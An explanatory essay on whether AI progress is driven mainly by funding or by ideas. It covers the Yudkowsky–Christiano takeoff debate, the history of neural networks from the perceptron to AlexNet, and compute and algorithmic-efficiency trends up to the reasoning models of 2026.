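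He adds that new techniques usually start out worse than old ones. Suppose an old method scores 100 on some test and improves by 10% a year, while a new one scores 10 and doubles every year. After three years the old method still leads by 133 to 80, but anyone who followed both could have predicted that the new one would lead by 160 to 146 a year later.

But although the best available score never jumps, it grows by 100% a year instead of 10% after the new method takes the lead. The same critic suggested that new ideas often show up as this kind of change in the rate of progress, and Christiano said this was broadly compatible with his view. So even if Christiano is right that AI will improve without sudden jumps, a discovery could still make its progress accelerate.

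A steady trend may depend on discoveries too. Alexander quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each approach improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next approach in time, but because it looks smooth, an observer could easily credit it to steady investment.

### Was Go neglected?

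In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky thinks this win broke the trend and surprised the field. Christiano thinks it shows what happens when a large laboratory first takes a neglected problem seriously. Zen, one of the leading programs before AlphaGo, was mostly the work of a single programmer.

Christiano tried to work out how far ahead of schedule DeepMind was. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and the expected score of a player with a lead of d points is

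E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind announced in 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano attributed at least two of those years to more computing power during play, and he thought that matches between versions of a program exaggerated the differences. He had started with an estimate of five or six years, and eventually settled on about ten.

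The first version of AlphaGo looks much less remarkable on Christiano's figures. Programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of handicap, every year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was four or five stones better than the best program of about four years earlier, and faster hardware accounted for one of those stones. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked a measure that made the result look predictable afterwards. Christiano replied that his graph of the trend dated from 2014. But Yudkowsky made the fair point that he couldn't remember anyone in the field announcing, a year beforehand, that programs were about to beat the champions.

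Yudkowsky and Christiano agree more than they seem to about why the advance happened. Yudkowsky said that no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build anything similar, which is close to saying that the problem was neglected. He thinks important technologies often come from work on neglected problems, however much money the wider field has, while Christiano expects such neglect to disappear as spending on AI grows.

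But neglect is probably not the whole explanation. Earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by playing out large numbers of games from the current position. Gwern points out that progress with this method had stalled, and that even in 2021 its pure form couldn't come near human champions. This partly conflicts with Christiano's figure of a steady stone a year, but a method can improve for a long time and still reach a limit. AlphaGo combined the search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. A team with DeepMind's budget in 2005, before researchers could train such networks well, might have achieved much less. Money and a new method reached Go at nearly the same time, so AlphaGo is poor evidence for either side.

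### What other technologies can tell us about AI

Alexander uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which people trade comparisons. One person says that AI will develop gradually because the Industrial Revolution did, and another replies that it will develop suddenly because the atomic bomb did. In the 2021 discussions, Bensinger questioned whether we can learn anything about AI from such comparisons.

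He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. Even limited and uncertain reasoning about physics would help that person estimate the bomb's power more than knowing that the first steam engines and telescopes had little effect. Similarly, he thinks the impact of the first AI that can do science as well as people depends on how scientific reasoning works, regardless of what happened with earlier inventions.

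Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that details can outweigh the historical record but thought the record was the right place to start. For example, few people have a fake skeleton hidden in their house, so a claim that a stranger named Alice has one should get less than a 10% chance. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween should raise that estimate a lot. Similarly, if one in 20 past technologies had a sudden huge impact, Shah would start with about a 5% chance that AI will too. The atomic bomb relied on entirely new physics, which was a good reason for a higher estimate. He saw no similar reason with AI, because he expected human-level AI to be a larger version of existing systems.

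Richard Ngo, who also took part, noted that history contains evidence about people as well as machines, such as how rarely anyone makes a great leap of insight. That evidence is still relevant even if AI works unlike any earlier technology, because human researchers still have to find the ideas, raise the money and decide what to try.

### Korzekwa's patterns

Korzekwa, who worked on the project that produced Grace's study of sudden jumps, looked for patterns in how major technologies develop. He says he has not rigorously checked these patterns. His examples are also a biased sample, because most came to his attention as possible cases of unusually abrupt progress.

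He found that the first version of a technology is almost always poor. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Theodore Maiman built that laser before rivals who were attempting designs with clearer practical uses that were harder to get right. This pattern supports Christiano, because a poor first version gives other people time to notice it and invest.

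Improvement often speeds up after the first version of a technology appears. From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Over 15 years, the new rate multiplied the intensity by about a billion, whereas the old rate would have multiplied it by less than three. Optical fibres had a similar but smaller effect on telecommunications, cutting the time performance took to double from six years to two.

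In these cases the new device came before the faster progress, so discovery seems to have caused the acceleration. But Korzekwa gives no spending figures, and a working laser presumably attracted a lot of money. He explains the acceleration by saying that a new device can still be improved in many easy ways, which is also how Christiano explains rapid progress in neglected fields.

Computer chips are a counterexample to this pattern, because their progress stayed very smooth through major changes in the underlying technology. Christiano would expect this, because chipmaking is a huge industry that spends a lot on research.

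Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, so its engineers solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa concludes that a government effort costing billions could also make the first version of a new AI capability powerful enough to be dangerous. The bomb complicates Christiano's view, because a huge budget helped to produce a jump. Christiano regards it as the outer limit of what is plausible, and notes that even the Manhattan Project cost only a couple of percent of what countries were spending on munitions.

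Korzekwa's other two patterns also point in different directions. One is that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one, which fits gradual progress. For example, intense flashes from explosively heated argon preceded the laser. The other is that experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Few researchers in the laser race expected the winning design to work. If they couldn't identify the right approach, investors probably couldn't either, which is Yudkowsky's point about secrets.

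### What would favour each side

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as a success for his own view without saying what he expected next. Part of the difficulty, Alexander explains, is that Yudkowsky's view is consistent with steady progress until shortly before the end, so the two views lead to much the same predictions for years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought an early win somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, but AI budgets had also grown enormously, so it doesn't show whether money or ideas were responsible.

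Christiano also made a rough forecast for Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in 2021. He suggested that its revenue might start below $10 million a year and double every year, which would keep it below $320 million a year after five doublings. Yudkowsky said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him much.

The table lists broader evidence that would help to decide between them.

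| Evidence | Favours Christiano | Favours Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on valuable tasks as spending grows | Smaller and more regular steps | Large jumps keep happening |
| Source of the biggest advances | Groups with the most money and computing power | Small groups using an approach that others ignored |
| New methods | Start out worse and take years to overtake old ones | Far ahead as soon as they work |
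| Rivals with similar budgets | Reach similar results within months | Stay behind until they learn the leader's idea |
| Years when spending is flat | Progress slows as easy improvements run out | A new idea can still speed it up |

Choosing the measure of progress in advance is important. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, roughly continued an existing trend on a standard test of predicting text. But Gwern argues that nobody could have predicted its new abilities from its score. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict gradual change in the revenue from AI and the jobs it does, which are closer to what people care about.

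Sudden changes in spending would also make the evidence harder to interpret. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if companies had spent a total of $100 billion on AI research and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. A jump in AI's abilities that year could come from the money alone, even if nobody had discovered a secret.

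## Why neural networks advanced slowly before 2012

In the 1980s, the governments of Japan and the United States suddenly raised AI spending. Together they committed about $1.4 billion to building intelligent machines, but most of the money went to approaches that later stalled. Neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, advanced slowly until 2012.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns from examples. Whenever its answer is wrong, a training procedure changes the weights slightly to bring the answer closer to the right one.

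The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and computer vision researchers quickly switched to neural networks. They had known most of AlexNet's basic design since 1989, so the slow progress between 1989 and 2012 is the hardest to explain.

### The limits of the perceptron

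The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's work. His machine received simple patterns through a grid of light sensors, and its weights were electrical dials that motors turned as it learned. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, Yann LeCun (2019) uses the machine as an example of how closely the history of neural networks is tied to hardware.

A perceptron has only one layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1, it switches on if

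w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a book about what such machines can't learn. The simplest case is "exclusive or", which means switching on when exactly one input is 1. For either input to work alone, each weight must be greater than t, so together they come to more than 2t. For the machine to stay off when both inputs are 0, t can't be negative. But then the two weights also come to more than t, so the machine switches on when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

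A second layer of units solves this problem. Researchers knew that, but they had no good general way to train the extra layer, because they couldn't tell from a wrong answer which weights inside the network to change. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, largely abandoned neural networks after the criticism and instead backed programs that manipulate symbols.

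### The cuts of the 1970s

British AI researchers lost funding after a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. According to a review by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, the report was meant to help the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, decide which AI projects to support. Lighthill described it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. His main complaint was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. The council then cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

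In the United States, military research money fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), reports that AI laboratories had to beg for small grants and make do with ageing computers.

These cuts did not end AI research, which Snodin and Kinniment consider self-sustaining from 1956. They also explain less of neural networks' slow progress than they seem to, because Lighthill was mostly criticising other approaches and neural networks had already lost much of their American support. The more important question is whether more funding in the 1970s would have produced the missing training method sooner.

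### Backpropagation

That method is backpropagation. After each answer, the computer works backwards through the layers and calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where the slope is the change in error per unit of change in the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2. Working backwards gives all the slopes for roughly the cost of a few ordinary runs of the network. Testing the weights one at a time would take 10,000 extra runs for a network with 10,000 weights.

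Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the mathematics behind backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, in 1970, but he did not apply it to them. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later proposed using it to train neural networks. Few people noticed until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a network trained this way could discover useful features in its data. The Navy's research office and a private charity, the System Development Foundation, funded their work. LeCun and David Parker independently developed similar methods at about the same time.

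The 16 years between Linnainmaa's publication and the 1986 demonstration are the best evidence that the loss of funding mattered. The mathematics needed no expensive equipment, but hardly anyone had a job that involved looking for it. However, the cluster of discoveries in the mid-1980s also fits the readiness view, since computers were by then cheap enough for researchers to try such ideas on their own machines.

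### Large budgets for other approaches

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers with many processors that would draw logical conclusions from stored facts and rules at the same time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. They built five types of parallel machine, including one with 512 processors (IPSJ Computer Museum).

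The machines built by Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project worked. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the enormous gains from using many processors at once. Critics complained that the project produced nothing commercial, but Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) replied in *Japan's technology policy* that its purpose was basic research. The project did not lead to a rapid improvement in AI.

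DARPA used the fear of Japanese competition to win support for its Strategic Computing Initiative. It spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman (2002) in *Strategic Computing*. The plan was to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists three military uses meant to attract the armed services: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

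Much of the AI work depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people who have interviewed experts. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. Engineers built much faster computers, but nobody found a practical way to write that many rules. An early medical system, MYCIN, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 would take more than 1,200 person-years. Large sets of rules also became hard to understand and maintain.

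The robotic vehicle had similar trouble with the real world. Engineers programmed it to find the edges of a road, but shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac caused errors. Its performance could change from one day to the next.

Some of the money was well spent. DARPA's researchers advanced parallel computing, and a service called MOSIS let students and academics have their own chip designs made cheaply. A planning program called DART helped organise supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director at the time said DART repaid 30 years of the agency's AI spending within months, though that is partly because moving an army is expensive.

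Other purchases went out of date quickly. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes how DARPA spent over $15 million on computers for its researchers, mostly machines built to run Lisp, the favourite programming language in AI. The researchers had asked for these machines, but by 1986 they preferred ordinary workstations, which could also run Lisp and cost a third or a quarter as much.

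In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern argues that the time was not ripe and that better management would not have saved the AI part of the programme. This argument would be circular if the failure were its only evidence, but expert systems still didn't scale after faster computers arrived, so computing speed was not holding them back. Neural networks could have made better use of the speed because they learn from examples and don't need hand-written rules.

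In 1983, DARPA's planners thought the technology was ready. A few successful expert systems had impressed them, but these turned out to be a poor guide to what larger ones could do.

### A small share for neural networks

Interest in neural networks returned in the late 1980s, and DARPA asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess them. The laboratory reviewed 77 applications and found only four in practical use, all running on personal computers. One monitored a factory that made fluorescent lights, and another was a single unit that cleaned up signals on long-distance telephone lines.

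The team concluded that hardware was limiting the field. A Sun-3 workstation could process about 250,000 connections between units per second. A Cray supercomputer could process 50 million, which was still only a twentieth of the rate the team estimated for a fly.

The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. DARPA instead announced $33 million over 17 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Neural networks therefore still received some funding, at nearly half the suggested annual rate, but DARPA promised it only for a trial period. More than 100 companies were also working on neural networks at the time, according to Popular Science's *From the archives*.

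### Moravec's thirty-year freeze

Moravec thought AI had stood still because the computers that most AI researchers used hardly got faster between 1960 and 1990, even though general computing power grew about 100,000-fold. He measured the computers' speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Approximate price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | Under 1 |
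| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Under 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Not given | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | $10,000 | About 1 |
| 1990 | Personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1998 | Not specified | Not given | 500 |

Until 1990, researchers used almost all the progress in computing to buy cheaper machines, and more of them, rather than more powerful ones. After that they could hardly buy anything cheaper, so the power available to each program began to double about every year. Moravec credits this growth with the sudden improvement in programs that read text, recognised speech and steered vehicles.

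Moravec's argument supports the funding view as well as the readiness view. Faster computers existed throughout the freeze in AI laboratories' computing power, but the laboratories couldn't afford them. Moravec says that all the money spent on AI over decades would not have been enough to buy and maintain one serious supercomputer. He adds that some leading researchers, including McCarthy, didn't think they needed more computing power.

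Chess is a useful comparison because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributes this to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS while playing chess.

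The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields seemed to need so much computing. They chose problems where they thought programs were limited by their knowledge, and faster machines might not have helped there. Expert systems support his objection. An experiment from 2022 helps show whether neural networks were more like chess or more like expert systems.

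### Rerunning a network from 1989

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 adjustable weights, learned from 7,291 small images and took three days to train on a Sun workstation. On 2,007 new images it made 102 mistakes, an error rate of about 5%.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022 for *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The original images were lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection. His laptop trained the network in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation. The copy made 82 mistakes. He then kept the network the same size and added newer methods one after another.

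| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 images |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| With a newer way of measuring error | 87 |
| Also with a newer way of adjusting weights | 72 |
| Also with training images shifted by a pixel | 43 |
| Also with dropout and a simpler unit | 32 |
| 1989 methods, about seven times the data | 54 |
| Newer methods and about seven times the data | 24 |

Dropout randomly switches off some units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Together, the newer methods cut mistakes by about 60%, while more data alone cut them by a third.

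Both improvements required more computation. The newer methods nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989. To use the larger set of images with the old methods, Karpathy showed the network about 5 million examples instead of 168,000. That is 30 times as much work, and would have taken about three months on the original workstation.

After this, he ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions help only with much larger networks, and a small version of a more recent design did worse than the old one. He concluded that someone sent back to 1989 with modern knowledge would soon need a bigger computer. So neural networks were more like chess, at least once people knew how to train them.

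The experiment probably overstates how much methods alone contributed. Karpathy already knew which methods worked because other people had spent decades trying alternatives on ever faster computers. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues more generally that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute", though it also notes that many of the essential ideas existed long before anyone could use them. The experiment also used only one small network on an easy task, so the percentages may not apply to harder tasks.

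LeCun's workstation was about ten times as fast as a PDP-10, so a laboratory in the late 1970s could have trained his 1989 network in roughly a month. That would have been a long time to occupy a shared machine, but it was possible. Few people were working on neural networks then, and hardly any of them knew about backpropagation. This explains why nobody had such a network by 1980 better than a shortage of computing does.

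### Video games, photographs and AlexNet

The computing power that neural networks needed after 1989 eventually came from chips made for video games. A graphics processor draws a game's images by doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, and a neural network uses much the same kind of arithmetic. People who wanted better-looking games had paid for years of improvement in these chips. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its processors much easier to use for other work, such as scientific simulations.

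Researchers also lacked a large set of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, began building one called ImageNet in about 2007. She had trouble winning government grants for it and relied on smaller ones, including some from Google and Microsoft. Her team collected pictures from the internet and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check what each picture showed. ImageNet grew to more than 14 million pictures, and an annual contest using part of it started in 2010.

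Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. They trained it for five to six days on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, using two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards that cost about $500 each when new. The network had about 60 million weights, over 6,000 times as many as LeCun's, but both used backpropagation and had a similar general design.

Programs in the ImageNet contest could make five guesses for each picture, and an error meant that none was right. The winner's error rate fell only from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, while the next best entrant's was 26.2%. The winner's error rate then fell to about 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014 and under 4% in 2015, so the faster progress continued after AlexNet.

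If Krizhevsky had chosen another project instead of AlexNet, somebody else would probably have won the ImageNet competition with a neural network within a few years. A Swiss team led by Dan Cireșan had already used graphics processors in 2011 to train a similar network, which recognised German traffic signs more accurately than human volunteers did.

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and by 2025 the largest training runs used roughly a billion times as many.

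AlexNet is good evidence that research readiness mattered, because the people who built it had a small budget. Money also mattered, because gamers' spending had funded the development of the graphics chips AlexNet ran on, and modest support from Canadian public bodies had helped Hinton keep working through the unpopular years. The expected payoff mattered too, but it came from selling games hardware rather than from recognising photographs.

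### Could more money have brought 2012 forward?

In 1990 no budget could have directly bought enough computing power to train AlexNet in a practical time. Moravec puts the speed of a supercomputer that year at about a billion calculations a second. At that rate, the training would have taken 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years. By 1998 the fastest supercomputers could do a trillion calculations a second, which would have cut the training time to about six days. Such a machine cost tens of millions of dollars, which a programme as large as Strategic Computing could have afforded.

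More generally, if the cost of computing halves every h years, a budget m times as large brings a given amount of computing forward by

h × log₂(m) years.

Moravec assumed that h was 1. He calculated that giving 1% of AI laboratories the equipment of the other 99% would have multiplied their computing power by 100, putting them about seven years ahead. AlexNet needed about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, so a laboratory with $1 million for hardware might have had enough computing power about ten years earlier, in 2002.

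Research takes more computing power than training AlexNet once, because researchers have to try many designs that fail. Moravec made a similar point about concentrating a budget on fewer researchers. In his model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have machines powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same total budget would have them in year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error by then.

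Special chips might have saved more time. In 1988, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory thought that within five or six years engineers could build neural network hardware that processed up to a trillion connections a second, close to the speed of AlexNet's graphics cards. Moravec's experience suggests this was optimistic. He found that special-purpose machines usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers had caught up. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a parallel computer with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer already provided 20.

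The photographs would have been harder to find before the internet was full of them, but labelling them would have been affordable. Three people spending ten seconds each on each of 1.2 million pictures would take 10,000 hours in total, which would cost $100,000 at $10 an hour. Even ten times that amount would have been small for a government programme.

The larger obstacle was that nobody knew a big network would work so well. Even Moravec, who argued strongly for more computing power, thought other methods were much better than neural networks for robots. In *GPT-2*, Dynomight imagines people who have only the technology of 2005 but know that a certain amount of computing is enough to train a useful language model, and thinks they would probably build one sooner than we did. Sponsors in the 1990s had no such assurance and would have had to pay for years of mediocre results.

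According to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, Japan's trade ministry followed its Fifth Generation computer project with a neural network project in the 1990s on a similar budget. Progress did not speed up, which suggests that money and the right general approach were not enough. This is weak evidence without a figure for how much of the budget went on training large networks.

A well-funded, long-term programme started in 1990 might have brought AlexNet's result forward by five to ten years. Most of that gain would have come from buying powerful computers in the late 1990s and early 2000s and paying more people to learn how to train large networks on them. The gain would have been larger than this if a few well-equipped groups could have found the methods that worked, but smaller if finding them required cheap graphics cards in hundreds of laboratories.

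## What has driven AI progress since 2012

AlexNet needed about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives these figures in *Our latest work* and finds that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Models improved quickly as spending grew, but spending may not account for all of the improvement, because researchers also found better methods during these years, and by 2026 AI models were helping to develop their successors.

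### Larger budgets, cheaper computing and longer runs

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI attributes most of this growth to increased spending. For the leading language models, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

A model's training compute is the product of three things:

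training compute = spending per day × days of training × operations per dollar

The cost of a training run rises about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that each year's runs last 1.4 times as long as the previous year's. Spending per day of training therefore rises about 2.5-fold a year (3.5 / 1.4). A dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier.

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days at $1 million a day. A year later it trains the next one for 140 days at $2.5 million a day, so the cost rises from $100 million to $350 million. Since each dollar also buys 49% more operations than the year before, training compute grows by 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2-fold. This is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly, though the match is partly luck, because the 49% figure covers only the years since 2023. Counted in doublings, larger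 budgets provide about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing the rest.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 by hardware and training time rather than spending. The number of chips in a training run rose 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6-fold a year, less than the measured 4.2-fold, because some of the figures are missing for many models. For models where all three are known, the product is 4.3.

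Runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that starts early has to use older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. If a run has to finish on a fixed date, starting it T years earlier makes its effective size proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T).

This is largest when T is 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI expects the leading companies to reach this limit around 2027. To keep training compute growing at the same rate after that, they would have to raise daily spending 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

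The largest data centres take about two years to build, so some of the computing power behind the models of 2026 reflects what investors believed in 2024. This delay matters when working out whether money or results came first.

### How researchers measure better methods

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers usually can't observe it directly, so they calculate what is left after accounting for compute, much as economists do when they estimate productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual model as

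C = A × T,

where C is a measure of the model's capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If capability on this scale rises 20-fold while compute rises fivefold, better methods get the credit for the remaining factor of four.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their main calculation leaves out the possibility that some methods help large models more than small ones, because their data showed little sign of it.

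In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with experiments. They took a small modern language model, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to do equally well. For most parts, the increase was less than twofold. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured total gain was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

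They then trained networks of several sizes using two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM. A transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, while an LSTM reads them one after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The results below come from extending these trends to the much larger computing budgets of 2023.

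| Change since 2012 | Gain at 2023 budgets | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6× | No |
| All together | about 3,360× | Mostly |

The 3,360-fold gain equals 11.7 doublings, and the first two changes account for 10.4 of them, or 88%. For very small models, all the period's improvements combined produced a gain of less than 100-fold.

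The 352 figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million adjustable weights, so a small error in the trend would change it a lot. LSTMs might also do better if people tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better training data may explain some of that gap, or the earlier estimate may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that it could be off by a factor of ten.

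If most of the gain does depend on scale, the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is misleading. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case, in which

C = min(A, T) × T.

In this model, better methods help only those with enough compute to use them. Suppose the quality of available methods, A, is 100 and a company raises its compute, T, from 10 to 100. Its capability rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 100 × 100 = 10,000, because its compute had limited how much it could benefit from those methods. The usual measure of progress in methods, capability divided by compute, would rise tenfold even though nobody had discovered a better method. A company whose compute stayed at 10 would gain nothing even if A rose to 1,000.

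The measured rate of AI progress can depend on which older model is the baseline. Many recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as budgets grow, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary transformers, they stay twice as efficient as budgets grow, so this comparison shows no yearly improvement.

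Funding is impossible to separate cleanly from readiness, because the budget and the method each determine how much the other achieves. A method that needs scale may go unnoticed until somebody pays for a large test. For example, researchers published a rule in 2020 for balancing network size against data that turned out to be wrong, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small.

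Money may also influence which methods people look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because they were training ever larger ones. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have worked more on small models and made faster progress there than Gundlach's experiments imply.

### Language models after the transformer

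Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. They trained the larger version of their translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, using about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Three years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than 10,000 times as many. OpenAI used a type of chip that Nvidia had launched in 2017, so both the method and the hardware had been available for three years.

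Spending on that scale also had a precedent. In 2017 DeepMind had used a roughly comparable amount of computing to train AlphaGo Zero to play Go. The willingness to spend that much on a program that predicts text came last.

That willingness grew as results came in. OpenAI's first GPT models, in 2018 and 2019, improved as they got larger, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", which describe how steadily a language model's errors fall as training compute grows. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the part of the error that training can remove was proportional to

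(training compute)^(−0.093),

so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of it. Unlike the sponsors of the 1990s, a company could now estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it, at least on this measure.

Funding therefore came last, and it came because people could see a payoff. This happened again after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

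If Gundlach's extrapolation is right, an LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much compute to match the transformers of 2023. (Christiano's factor of three was for an older design that people had kept improving.) With compute growing fivefold a year, making up that difference would have taken about three and a half years. The delay would probably have been longer, since worse results would have attracted less money.

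### Reasoning models from 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

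In a first analysis, Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Capabilities Index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

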